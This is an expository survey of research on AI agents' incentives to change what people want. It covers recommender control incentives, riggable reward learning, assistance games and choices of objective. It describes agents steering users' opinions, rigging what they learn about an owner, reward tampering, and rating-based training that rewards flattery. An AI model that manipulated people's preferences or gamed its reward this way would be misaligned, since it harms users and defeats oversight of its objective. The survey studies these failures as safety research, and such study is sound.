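Real recommenders make many decisions, while the theorem covers one. An analyst can treat the whole policy as a single decision, but Everitt and colleagues note that this obscures which decision an incentive belongs to. The analyst can instead examine one decision while holding the policy for the others fixed, but whether an incentive exists can then depend on that fixed policy. In Carey's example, a lock opens when both of its dials are set to 9. If the agent sets one dial to 9, it has an incentive to control the other, but if it sets the first to 8, the other dial has no effect on whether the lock opens. Even so, Carey proves that if no path exists after the analyst replaces all the other decisions with chance events,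 the agent has no incentive at the remaining decision, whatever policy it follows for the others.

### Removing the path

To remove this incentive, *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the recommender for the clicks one would predict from the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. The prediction depends on the posts and on the model of original opinions. Influenced opinions still respond to the posts, but they no longer affect the utility, so by the same test the recommender no longer has an incentive to control them.

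In the two-post example, the rousing post now scores 0.3 for the present and 0.3 for later, because the prediction leaves out the change in the user. Both posts score 0.6, so the recommender now has no incentive to choose or avoid the rousing post.

With other figures, the redesign changes the choice. Armstrong and Gorman criticize the approach in *counterfactual control incentives*, and a commenter on their post gives a case where it helps. A system selects five posts to show in sequence, and the user leaves after declining any of them. The user clicks on a cat post half the time. A panda post gets a click only 40% of the time, but a user who clicks on one develops a taste for pandas and clicks on every panda post that follows. Five panda posts bring an average of 2 clicks, and five cat posts about 0.97. If the system ignores the change in taste, it predicts only about 0.66 clicks from the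 pandas and shows the cats instead.

### Influence without a gain

Removing the incentive does not stop the influence. Suppose the rousing post draws 0.35 clicks now instead of 0.3. The redesigned recommender scores it at 0.65 and the plain post at 0.6, so it always shows the rousing post. Users end up just as roused as they were under the old objective, even though the recommender gains nothing from their being roused.

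Carey defines a broader concept, the *impact incentive*, to cover such side effects. The analyst chooses a baseline policy, a measure of distance and a threshold. There is an impact incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, its value differs from its value under the baseline policy by more than the threshold. The comparison uses the same random inputs for both policies, so it compares what happens to a user with what would have happened to the same user under the baseline policy.

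The test for an impact incentive requires only that the decision can affect both the variable and some utility, even if the variable itself does not affect that utility. If the decision cannot affect the variable, no policy changes it. If the decision cannot affect any utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so nothing forces the agent to depart from it. Influenced opinions pass the test both before and after the redesign because the posts still affect them.

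Carroll and colleagues' influence incentive is close to an impact incentive with inaction as its baseline, but they compare probability distributions, while Carey compares individual outcomes. For example, users left alone might take up chess or cycling with equal probability, while every optimal policy for a recommender switches each user to the other hobby. Half the users still play chess, so the distribution is the same and there is no influence incentive. But every user has a different hobby from the one they would have had, which can count as an impact incentive. Comparing distributions is more practical, as Carey also notes, because experiments can measure them, whereas nobody can observe the same user under two policies at once.

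An instrumental control incentive is narrower than an influence incentive in that it excludes side effects. But it is not simply a special case, because it compares the optimal decision with any alternative, not just with inaction. Four versions of the two-post example show the difference, with the plain post counting as "do nothing":

| Version | Rousing post scores | Plain post scores | Instrumental control incentive | Influence incentive |
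|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roused users click more later | 0.8 | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| Scored on original opinions | 0.6 | 0.6 | no | no |
| The same, but the rousing post draws 0.35 now | 0.65 | 0.6 | no | yes |
| Roused users make only 0.1 later clicks | 0.4 | 0.6 | yes | no |

In the last version, the recommender shows the plain post and leaves its users as they were. If their opinions responded as they would to the rousing post, the score would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, so this version meets the definition of an instrumental control incentive. The agent gains by controlling the users' opinions, but the best way to control them is to avoid rousing anyone. An instrumental control incentive on preferences is therefore a reason to investigate which change, if any, the agent gains from.

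A designer worried about side effects can subtract a penalty from the agent's score for moving the user's preferences away from a baseline. Carey points out that this creates an instrumental control incentive where there may have been none, because preferences now affect the score and the agent gains by holding them near the baseline. In their tutorial slides *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) describe the aim of such penalties as avoiding change. They contrast these penalties with path-specific objectives, which count only effects that bypass a chosen variable and so give the agent no reason to try to change it.

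### Whether the agent intends the change

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention by a related calculation. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it once that outcome was guaranteed. In their example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys someone else's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend its destruction, even though he foresees it.

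For an agent that follows policy π when it could have followed π′, the central condition is

E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U_{Y_π}],

where Y_π is the outcome that π produces. Y can be a set of outcomes, since people often act for several reasons at once, but it must contain nothing superfluous. The full definition also restricts the guarantee to the circumstances in which the agent's choice matters. A recommender does not intend someone to "watch" by falling asleep with the app on if it could not have affected that.

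In the original two-post example, the recommender intends to rouse its users, because the plain post would do just as well if they were going to be roused anyway. It would earn 0.3 now and 0.5 later, the same 0.8 total as the rousing post. In the redesigned version, where the rousing post draws 0.35 clicks now, rousing users is a side effect. Even if they were going to be roused anyway, the plain post would earn 0.6, less than the rousing post's 0.65.

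Ward and colleagues test for intention by giving the alternative action the effects of the chosen one, whereas an analyst testing for an instrumental control incentive gives the optimal action the effects of an alternative. The two tests can give different results when there are several reasons for an action. Suppose the original objective applies and the rousing post draws 0.35 clicks now, for a total of 0.85. Without its effect on opinions it would earn 0.65, so there is an instrumental control incentive. But if users were guaranteed to be roused either way, the plain post would earn 0.8, which is still less than 0.85. Rousing users is therefore not a sufficient reason on its own to choose the rousing post, and it counts as intended only together with the extra clicks now.

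Intention also depends on what the agent believes, while the incentive depends on how the world actually works. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is on his way to kill his uncle when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, not knowing it is his uncle. Louis thinks the pedestrian is someone else, so he does not intend this death. Similarly, a recommender that represents its users only as click histories may have an incentive to change their preferences without intending to, in this sense. Despite these differences, Ward and colleagues prove that the test on the diagram is the same, and that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility.

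Because an AI system's beliefs are hard to read, the researchers also define intention by behavior. If the system acts differently once an outcome is guaranteed, it had intended to bring about that outcome. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 by telling it that the user might be having a heart attack and asking whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call emergency services. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin instead, so by this definition it had intended to get an ambulance called.

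Another of their trials shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. A more plausible explanation is that the added sentence made the request look more dangerous. An experimenter who tried to guarantee that a recommender's users were roused would have to avoid changing anything else the system responds to.

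### Strength and errors

The diagram does not show how strong an incentive is. If roused users made 0.301 later clicks instead of 0.5, the diagram would be the same and the incentive would still exist, but the gain would be a thousandth of a click, which a learner might never detect. Carey notes that measuring strength requires detailed knowledge of the effects, and that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the diagram allows it.

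The test also depends on drawing the right diagram, and two reasonable diagrams of the same system can give opposite results. Carey credits Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with an example about Q-learning. If an analyst treats the whole learning system as the agent, its action affects the next state, which affects its reward, so the diagram allows an incentive to control the next state. If the analyst treats only the part that picks the action with the highest estimated value as the agent, its utility is that estimate, which depends on the present state and the action. The next state is then not on a path to utility, so the diagram rules out the incentive. The system is the same under both diagrams, and its effects on the next state may be just as closely tuned to its reward.

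The redesigned recommender could fail in the same way. Suppose its developers train the click predictor on the total clicks of users who saw each post. The predictor uses only original opinions and posts as inputs, so the diagram has no path through influenced opinions. But the predictor still learns a value of 0.8 for the rousing post and 0.6 for the plain one, and the recommender keeps rousing its users. Carey and colleagues suggested in 2020 that developers could prevent this by showing each user only one post during training, or by having the predictor assume that posts do not affect one another. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post objected that the assumption is false in practice and that showing one post per user yields little data.

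Armstrong and Gorman themselves describe a failure that can occur even when the predictor takes influenced opinions as a separate input. In their example, a mobile game sells a longsword and an equally effective but more expensive mace. It matches a new player against a stronger opponent so that the player will buy the weapon that beat them. Losing to the mace makes the player overrate it, but also teaches the player how to use one. The designers want the system to stop distorting the player's ranking of the weapons, so they have it predict purchases as if that ranking had not changed. But the system always observes the changes in ranking and skill together, so it may learn to predict purchases from skill instead, which fits the data equally well. In that case, holding the ranking fixed makes no difference, and the system keeps choosing opponents with maces.

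In reply, a member of the team behind *Agent Incentives* agreed that an agent can still influence a variable that has no control incentive. The team had added "instrumental" to the name "control incentive" to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than a side effect, since the agent could learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. His example supports him to the extent that the system cannot tell the two explanations apart. Data on players who learned to use the mace without overrating it would let the system do so, but Armstrong and Gorman expect such players to be rare and unusual, perhaps an artist who buys the mace for its looks.

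Experiments can also help researchers draw the diagram. The 2023 tutorial describes a procedure in which researchers intervene on the parts of a system to see which affect which. They identify decisions as the parts that adapt when their consequences change. Carey cautions that the result still depends on which variables the researchers choose to treat as fixed mechanisms. In the recommender's diagram, for example, the model of the user's opinions comes before the posts and does not respond to them. If the system keeps learning from its users, an accurate diagram would also need an arrow from the posts to the later version of that model.

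## How an agent can steer what it learns about a person's preferences

An agent that keeps learning about a person while acting for them also affects the evidence it learns from. If its score depends on the preferences it ends up attributing to that person, it can raise that score by steering what it learns about them, for example by changing what they want.

### From observations to a belief

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) state this problem in general form in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. Their agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each. The complete record of actions and observations is its *history*, h. A *learning process*, ρ, maps each complete history to a probability for every candidate reward function R, written P(R | h, ρ). Armstrong noted in an earlier forum post, *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, that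 any method of learning rewards amounts to such a map, whether the agent questions people, watches them or cooperates with them.

The agent looks for the policy π with the highest value of

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h).

The agent scores each whole history its policy could produce, using the reward functions it would believe in after that history. If it had a single known R, it could raise V only by producing histories that score highly under R. Because its beliefs about R depend on the history, it can also raise V by producing histories that lead it to believe in an R that gives higher scores.

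An agent can arrive at the same belief about a person's preferences by asking about them or by changing them. A robot that asks its owner what to do and hears "cook" may reach the same belief as a robot that first talked its owner into wanting a cooked meal. The mathematics also covers an owner who gives a false answer but whose preferences haven't changed, though that is corrupted feedback, not a preference shift.

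### The cooking-and-washing robot

Armstrong's post *Reward function learning* describes a household robot that does not yet know whether its job is to cook or to wash. To illustrate what the robot can gain, suppose it gets a reward of 10 for cooking if the owner wants that, 4 for washing if the owner wants that, and 0 for the wrong task. These figures are invented, and the owner is equally likely to want either task. The robot can ask the owner without losing any reward, or it can make the owner want cooking, which reduces its reward by 2.

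| What the robot does | Owner first wanted cooking | Owner first wanted washing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, then does the task | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Makes the owner want cooking and cooks, and the new wish counts | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Does the same, but only the earlier wish counts | 8 | −2 | 3 |

If the new wish counts, steering beats honest learning by 1. It raises the value of half the cases from 4 to 10, which adds 3 on average, but the act of steering reduces the value by 2. Steering is worthwhile whenever that reduction is less than 3. If only the earlier wish counts, steering is a waste. However, a robot that held to the earlier wish forever would risk lock-in, serving a preference the owner would otherwise have left behind.

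In Armstrong's first version, the robot sets its own task by pushing one of two levers. Its best plan is to cook two pizzas and then walk over to the lever that makes cooking its task. The walk itself earns nothing, and Armstrong says it serves to "justify" what the robot has already done. A robot that learned from its owner might similarly cook a meal nobody wanted and then persuade the owner to want it.

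### Riggable and influenceable learning

The 2020 paper defines two properties that would prevent some or all of this steering. Its running example is a child choosing between banking, which gives a reward of 10, and medicine, which gives a reward of 1. The child asks one parent which career is right and adopts the answer.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on the environment, and the agent's history serves only as evidence about which environment it is in. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives a probability P(R | η, μ) for each reward function in each possible environment μ, such that for every history

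P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h).

Uninfluenceable learning is ordinary Bayesian updating. In an earlier post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, Armstrong described it as learning whose outcome depends only on an outside fact the agent can't control. If the child knows that the parents agree, but not which career they favor, the process is uninfluenceable because asking either parent reveals the same fact.

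A learning process is *unriggable* if no policy changes the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with. That is, from any point in the history onwards, the expected value of

Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R

is the same for every policy. Suppose the child thinks each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of "banker" is one half, so the process is unriggable.

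The learning process is still influenceable, because in the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the answer depends on which parent the child asks. No rule η can fit this case, since it would have to make banking correct with certainty in that environment to match the mother's answer, and medicine correct with certainty to match the father's.

If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is *riggable*, because the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues remark that this isn't really learning. The household robot that makes its owner want cooking is also rigging, since it raises the probability of cooking from one half to one.

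Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because Bayesian beliefs about a fixed fact average out to the starting belief however the agent gathers its evidence. The converse holds only in a limited sense. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history, so both lead to the same optimal behavior. But the counterpart can require odd reward functions, so the agent may behave as if it were learning a fact that nobody wanted it to learn. For the child with independent parents, for example, the correct reward when both would say "banker" becomes one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

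An agent can reverse what it learns even when the learning process is unriggable. In the paper's chess example, a coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and it normally earns its reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can take an action that swaps the reward, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of a reward for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still gains by swapping, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

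Armstrong's post gives a household version in which the robot can ask either an adult or an infant who answers at random. With the invented figures above, a robot that obeys the infant still gives itself an average score of 7. The infant's answer matches what the adult wants only half the time, so the result is worth 3.5 to the adult on average.

### Accepting a loss under every candidate

Rigging can lead an agent to choose a policy even when another policy is guaranteed to score higher under every candidate reward function. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*.

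In the example, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking the mother now lowers the reward by 1, whichever career is correct. Under the banker's reward, asking the father would yield 10 and asking the mother 9. Under the doctor's reward, asking the father would yield 1 and asking the mother 0. Asking the father is better under either reward, but the child asks the mother because her answer leads to a score of 9 as a banker, while the father's leads to a score of 1 as a doctor.

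The steering robot makes the same kind of sacrifice. Cooking at once without asking would score 10 if cooking was right and 0 if washing was. Steering first and then cooking would score 8 or −2, which is 2 points less in each case. The robot still prefers to steer, because it expects 8 from steering and only 5 from cooking while uncertain.

An agent that maximizes the value of an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. By the theorem, a process is riggable if and only if some relabeling of its candidate reward functions that preserves weighted averages makes the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A particular riggable agent may therefore behave well. If the penalty for steering were 4 instead of 2, the robot would ask its owner honestly, although it could still rig the answer.

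The researchers also trained agents by Q-learning on a small grid, with the father one square west of the start and the mother two squares east. Money to the north was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope to the south was worth 1 to a doctor, and each turn reduced the reward by 0.1. They compared the standard agent with a counterfactual one, for which the correct career was whatever the mother would have said if the agent had followed a default policy of going straight to her. This is a case of a path-specific objective. They treated the mother's counterfactual answer as the true standard for both agents.

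| Answers the parents would give | Standard agent | Its own estimate | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

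In the first case, the agent asks a question whose answer it already knows, because the answer counts only once it is in the history. In the second, it does not ask, because asking would commit it to the less rewarding career. No parent changes their mind in any of these runs. The agent steers by choosing whom to ask or whether to ask, so the experiments demonstrate the incentive to rig the learning process, but not how easily an agent could do so by changing what a person wants.

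### Why learning from people is hard to protect

In *Reward function learning*, Armstrong warns that anything involving human feedback is generally riggable, because the agent's actions affect the feedback. The 2020 paper adds that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore decide a great deal in advance. Armstrong suggests that a little rigging may be acceptable if it brings other benefits, and that researchers should try to measure and limit it.

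Being uninfluenceable is not enough either. An agent that never learns anything has this property, and so does one that finds out what the adult wants and does the opposite.

A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed that the agent ask the most informative questions, under the rule that no series of questions can be expected to shift its estimates in a particular direction. Armstrong replied that this rule is his definition of unriggable. He also thought that informative questions could be highly manipulative, for example by leading a person to conclude that they want a lobotomy and a life of drugged pleasure. The commenter answered that if the agent could predict that conclusion, it would learn nothing new by asking.

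Armstrong's more basic objection is that when an AI asks people about their preferences, it has three effects that nobody can cleanly separate: the AI learns something, the people learn something about themselves, and they form new preferences. He argues that the last effect is essential because human preferences are so contradictory and incomplete. If he is right, there may be no prior fact about a person's preferences for an uninfluenceable process to discover.

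### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, such a fact exists by assumption. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a human and an assistant interact to maximize a shared reward function. Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed it in 2016 as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior.

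In the basic version, the human knows the preferences θ and the assistant does not. The assistant starts with a prior, a probability for each possible θ. The human acts, the assistant updates its probabilities, and then the assistant acts. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), both players know the prior, so the human can work out what the assistant believes and account for it. This gives the human a reason to choose actions that teach the assistant about θ. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, finds that such teaching can make assistance substantially more efficient than methods such as imitation.

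The parameter θ, which represents the person's preferences, has no time index here, unlike θₜ in the earlier models, and the assistant's actions don't affect it. A causal diagram of the game therefore has no arrow from the assistant's decisions to θ, so the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on the person's preferences. Learning is also uninfluenceable, because θ determines which reward function is correct and the assistant only gathers evidence about it.

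The household robot would behave well in this model. If it did something that made every owner say "cook", it would know that the answer carried no information about θ. It would still think washing equally likely to be right, so it would value this plan at 3 and choose to ask honestly, which it values at 7. But the robot has no incentive to steer the answer only because the model leaves out the possibility of changing the owner.

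Larger assistance games give the assistant far more to learn about the person's goal, but the goal still doesn't change while the assistant learns it. Earlier work used about ten or fewer reward parameters, while the environment in *AssistanceZero* has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

### When real preferences change

An assistant may assume that a person's preferences are fixed when they can change. If it plans with a model built on that assumption, it will not try to change them, because the model does not include that possibility. But it may change them by accident and then take the new preferences as evidence of what the person wanted all along. If it instead learns by trial and error from the rewards people actually give, any gain from changing their preferences counts toward its score, even if its model treats preferences as fixed.

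If designers let the assistant's actions influence θ and scored the assistant by real-time reward, the influence incentive that Carroll and colleagues analyzed could return.

Some researchers have taken a smaller step and modeled people who are still discovering what they like. Russell calls this discovery a preference *update* and distinguishes it from a preference *change*. He has never eaten durian, a fruit that some people love and others compare to sewage, and he would learn whether he likes it by tasting it. A preference change is caused by something other than evidence about what one already prefers, which in the extreme case could be drugs or brain surgery.

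In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who learns by trying options and seeing how rewarding each is, while a robot decides which option they get. A robot that assumes the person already knows their preferences will infer the wrong ones. The researchers therefore want the robot to model how the person learns and to influence that learning, so that the person knows their preferences better and the two do better together. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies the related problem of inferring a reward function from someone whose behavior changes as they learn.

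*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets preferences change between rounds. In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only that action before responding. Both then receive the same reward. The paper gives efficient learning algorithms for the two players that earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, minus a shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

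These guarantees depend on the whole sequence of preferences being fixed before play begins. The person's preferences may change every round, but the assistant's actions cannot influence them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally when preferences can respond to earlier rounds. This is a worst-case result, in which an adversary may choose each new preference to defeat the players. Real people seldom behave this way, so an assistant might do well with them even though the general guarantee fails.

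### Russell's reply

Russell, who worked on assistance games from early on, accepts that they have a problem with plasticity, the tendency of preferences to change with experience. In *If We Succeed* (2022) he asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell rejects a ban on machines changing human preferences as impossible, because merely having a useful robot in the house is likely to change them. He proposes instead that machines learn people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about which processes of preference change are acceptable. He specifies processes because wanting a particular change often amounts to already having the new preference. For example, someone who wishes to want less cake already prefers a future with less cake, and needs help acting on that preference.

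Russell's examples of acceptable processes include traveling widely, joining a lively intellectual community and taking time alone to reflect. He calls them *preference-neutral* because people who undertake them do not expect their preferences to change in any particular direction. Preference neutrality resembles the condition for unriggable learning and has a similar weakness. An unriggable agent can still ask an infant for instructions, and Russell concedes that a blow to the head may be preference-neutral without being a good way to acquire better preferences.

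The machine would also have to learn the meta-preferences from people whom it influences. It could make an owner want cooking, or make them more relaxed about having their wants changed, and the second might be more useful to it. Learning meta-preferences therefore requires its own protection against rigging. Russell's proposal, which he presents only as one possible solution, does not supply this. In a later talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), he still described plasticity as one of the major philosophical problems for this approach, though he reported some progress in understanding it.

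## Whether serving current rather than future preferences removes the incentive

Russell asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022 or the person of 2035. Serving the person of 2022 throughout may remove the machine's incentive to change what that person wants, depending on how the designer computes the machine's score and what the person does in the meantime. The reasoning is that the person's preferences in 2035 would never affect the score, so the machine should have no reason to interfere with them.

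### Whose preferences go into the sum

Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward with several objectives that use the same reward functions R_θ but choose θ differently. Five of these objectives appear below, and each sum over t runs from 0 to H − 1.

- *Initial reward*, Σ R_{θ_0}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), scores every step by the preferences the person held at the start.
- *Final reward*, Σ R_{θ_H}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), scores every step by the preferences the person holds at the end.
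- *Natural-shifts reward*, Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), scores each step by the preferences the person would have held at that step if the agent had done nothing, weighted by their probability.
- *Constrained real-time reward* is the real-time sum, Σ R_{θ_t}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), but the agent may only use policies that leave natural preference evolution as it was, so that P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).
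- *Privileged reward*, Σ R_{θ*}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), scores every step by a single θ* that the designer considers the correct one.

Bob's case shows how far apart these are. Original Bob scores inaction 10 and conspiracy content −100, while converted Bob scores them −100 and 100. If Bob starts with his original outlook and the horizon is ten steps, the totals are:

| Objective | System does nothing | System always shows conspiracy content |
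|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 100 | 800 |
| Final | 100 | 1,000 |
| Initial | 100 | −1,000 |
| Natural-shifts | 100 | −1,000 |
| Constrained real-time | 100 | not allowed |
| Privileged, original Bob | 100 | −1,000 |
| Privileged, converted Bob | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Final reward gives the system the strongest incentive to convert Bob. Real-time reward counts original Bob's objection to the first showing, but final reward replaces that objection with converted Bob's approval. Converting him therefore scores higher, 100 against 10, even with a horizon of one step. People left to themselves may judge better in hindsight, which is the usual argument for final reward, but here the system produced Bob's later judgment by converting him.

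Initial and natural-shifts reward give the same result for Bob because he would not have changed unaided. They give different results for a teenager who will outgrow a taste in music, because only natural-shifts reward follows the teenager's expected development. Neither rewards helping someone become better than they would have been anyway. Diana, tired on her couch, would stay tired without her AI trainer, so a trainer with either objective never nudges her to work out. Constrained real-time reward is even more restrictive, and in most of the paper's examples it only allows the AI to do nothing. That would be a strange result for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, since people use them in order to change.

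With privileged reward, the whole difficulty becomes choosing θ*. Carroll and colleagues put Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) in this category. Yudkowsky proposed serving what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, among other improvements. Nobody is ever in that state of mind, so nobody can report the preferences that come with it.

### What training on human ratings rewards

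The usual way to train chatbots on people's comparisons of their answers is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. A model learns to predict which answers raters choose, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the model scores highly. Carroll and colleagues consider the standard version close to final reward. Raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their state of mind. If the answer made them more trusting, their rating reflects that trust rather than what they would have thought beforehand. This would explain why such training can encourage flattery.

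They acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat strained. It treats every token (a word or piece of a word) as a step at which the chatbot can shift the rater's preferences, and it assumes that raters return to the same starting state before each new answer. If a step is instead a whole conversational turn, the same training looks myopic, because it usually rewards only the next answer. The rater is also often someone other than the eventual user. In that case the direct incentive is to influence raters, and it is unclear how far this carries over to users.

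The timing of the feedback also affects which objective the training resembles. If users rated every reply during a normal conversation, training on the sum of the ratings would be closer to real-time reward. A single rating at the end would be closer to final reward, and the chatbot would have the whole conversation to influence that rating. If developers learned a user's wishes once and then trained the chatbot on long simulated conversations scored by those wishes, the objective would resemble initial reward.

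These comparisons all depend on three idealized assumptions: the agent's inputs reveal the person's state of mind, people in the same state change in the same way, and training covers the states the agent will meet. When these fail, the learned reward mixes judgments from different people in different states of mind. Carroll and colleagues liken it to a privileged reward whose θ* nobody chose, and see no reason to expect it to strike the right balance.

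Even where the comparison with final reward holds, "final" means the end of an answer or a conversation. According to *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for their users' well-being, platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed the user's behavior or helped with the original problem. A rating can therefore reward an influence that lasts only until the conversation ends.

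### The case for present preferences

*Agent Incentives* gives the simplest example of scoring by present preferences, a recommender redesigned so that it is rewarded for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. A separately trained model predicts the clicks and stays frozen while the user changes. The system can still raise the predicted clicks, so it has an incentive to show posts that suit the user.

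Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a version for agents that keep receiving new objectives. Their subject is broader than preference shifts, since it includes agents that rewrite their own reward program. Their agent has a reward function θₖ at time k, which its user can update and its own actions can alter. A standard agent at time k maximizes the sum of R(sₜ; θₜ) over the remaining steps, so it can gain by changing θₜ into something easier to satisfy. The alternative, *current-reward-function optimization*, maximizes

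Σ R(sₜ; θₖ), for t = k + 1 to m,

where m is the last step. The agent simulates possible futures and scores all of them by the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. It differs from initial reward in that k advances. Tomorrow the agent will plan again, using tomorrow's reward function.

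All these designs rely on the same argument. The score contains θ₀ or θₖ and no later θ, so two histories with the same states and actions get the same score even if the person's later preferences differ. Changing those preferences therefore doesn't directly raise the agent's score.

Changing a person's preferences may still raise the agent's score indirectly, because what the person wants can affect what happens next in the world. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the agent's action can change the person's preferences, which can change the state of the world and therefore the score. This can happen with an assistant whose score depends on what Alice actually eats, but not with the frozen click model, whose predictions depend only on the posts and the user's original opinions. Even without this indirect effect, the agent can still change people, or keep them from changing, as a side effect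 of whatever increases its reward.

### Lock-in

Suppose somebody else has already converted Bob when the system starts. His initial preferences are then those of converted Bob, so under initial reward the system shows him conspiracy content at every step and keeps him converted. If he recovers by chance and objects to the content, the system still shows it and converts him again, because only the preferences he started with count.

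Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They adapted the term from "value lock-in", where advanced AI fixes the values of an entire society, and apply it to a system that keeps one person "unnaturally" in one state. In Bob's case, the system gains nothing if he stays converted. His preferences don't affect the outside world, which has only one state, and the content would score 100 by his initial preferences whatever he later thought of it. An analyst who checked only for an instrumental control incentive would therefore find none and miss the influence incentive.

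A more realistic example is a therapy chatbot trained on a personalized model of what its user wants at the start. If the user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

An agent's behavior can also become locked in while the person changes freely. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of language-model agents with persistent memory, warns that a stored preference can harden into a default that the agent keeps applying after the preference should no longer guide it. Current benchmarks for handling preferences give higher scores for closer adherence, and the survey found none that rewards an agent for correctly declining to apply a preference it had stored. A designer who relied on these benchmarks could therefore make this lock-in worse while improving the agent's scores.

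### Derek, who wants to be a poet

Serving initial preferences can also move a person away from them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate the life.

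Under initial reward, the assistant encourages him at every step. His initial preferences give the resulting life a high score, but his later preferences give it −10 for every step the assistant keeps him in it. Carroll and colleagues note that the later score could be arbitrarily low without changing the assistant's behavior, because the objective doesn't include it.

The assistant gains nothing from the change in Derek's preferences, since it would score equally well if he loved being a poet. His aversion is a by-product of a life that his earlier self wanted, because every route to the outcome his initial preferences rank highest also leads to the aversion.

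Natural-shifts reward gives the same result, because Derek would have gone on dreaming of poetry if left alone. Under final reward, the assistant encourages him until the last step and then stops, so that he ends up wanting to be a poet again and approves of the time he spent as one. Under real-time reward and its constrained version, the assistant leaves him alone. With a long horizon, the assistant therefore converts the original Bob but not Derek under real-time reward, and does the opposite under initial reward.

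Whether the assistant wrongs Derek is debatable. Parfit discusses a "present-aim theory", which says it is rational to act on one's present aims without giving special weight to future ones, and Carroll and colleagues see initial reward as broadly similar. People knowingly give up happiness for an ambition, but Carroll and colleagues find it undesirable for a system to keep someone constantly unhappy for a goal they no longer hold. Much depends on why Derek comes to hate the life. If he was wrong about what poets do all day, he has learned something, much as Russell would by tasting durian, and a reward function based on accurate beliefs might never have sent him there. If he understood the life perfectly and then changed, better information wouldn't have helped.

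In another of the paper's examples, which the researchers admit is somewhat implausible, the assistant changes a person's preference in order to satisfy his original one. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. To serve his initial wish, the assistant makes him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, which raises his score by his initial preferences from −1 to 0. By his new preferences, the same two units score −5, because he now misses his target and worries about it. Even though the assistant uses initial reward, it gains by changing what Charlie wants, because what he wants determines how much he drinks.

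### Ten days of dinners

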